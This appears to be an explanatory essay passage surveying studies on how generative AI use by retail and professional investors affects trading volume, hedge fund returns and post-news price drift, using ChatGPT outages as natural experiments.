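ChatGPT sometimes goes down for a few hours for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If investors rely on it, their trading should change during these outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested this in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Volatility and the short-run price impact of trades also fell, as they would if fewer informed investors were trading. The researchers also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

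Generative AI has a modest effect on how much private investors trade. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared five-minute periods and found that their trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during outages of generative AI tools. The decline remained when she excluded days with news about the company, so much of it may be unrelated to reading headlines. But many investors use these tools. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information.

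A study described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) also measured the direction of trades. Private investors began to trade in line with AI ratings of news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped during outages, as the adoption theory requires of inattentive investors. But short sellers had traded in line with such ratings for years before ChatGPT, in a sample that starts in 2010. The researchers infer that short sellers already had similar tools, though skilled ones might have read the news correctly themselves. Either way, the drift after bad news about small companies lasted until at least 2022, even though the traders best placed to exploit it understood the news. The cost and difficulty of short selling would explain this better than a shortage of traders who understand the news, and ChatGPT doesn't make shares easier to borrow.

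Professional investors may have gained more. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that didn't. The study used outages to check that AI caused the difference, and traced the gains partly to the funds' AI specialists. Other types of funds had no significant gains. Five percentage points a year is about 2 bp a day, far below the GPT-4 portfolio's 34 bp but still enough to matter to a fund's clients.

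These studies are good evidence that investors use language models and that this use affects trading. They are weaker evidence that adoption reduced the drift after headlines, because lower volume during an outage doesn't show that prices react more slowly to news.

The results from 2026 don't show whether adoption has removed the drift either. Dehkordi and colleagues found no drift in S&P 500 companies in their sealed test, but Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found none in the largest third of companies between 2021 and 2024. In Kargarzadeh and colleagues' data, the raw reversal after news shrank from 0.49 percent in 2024 to 0.18 percent in 2026, but the adjusted drift was small in every year, so the change mostly reflects the benchmark. If adoption has removed the drift, the change should be visible in small companies after bad news, where drift existed before.
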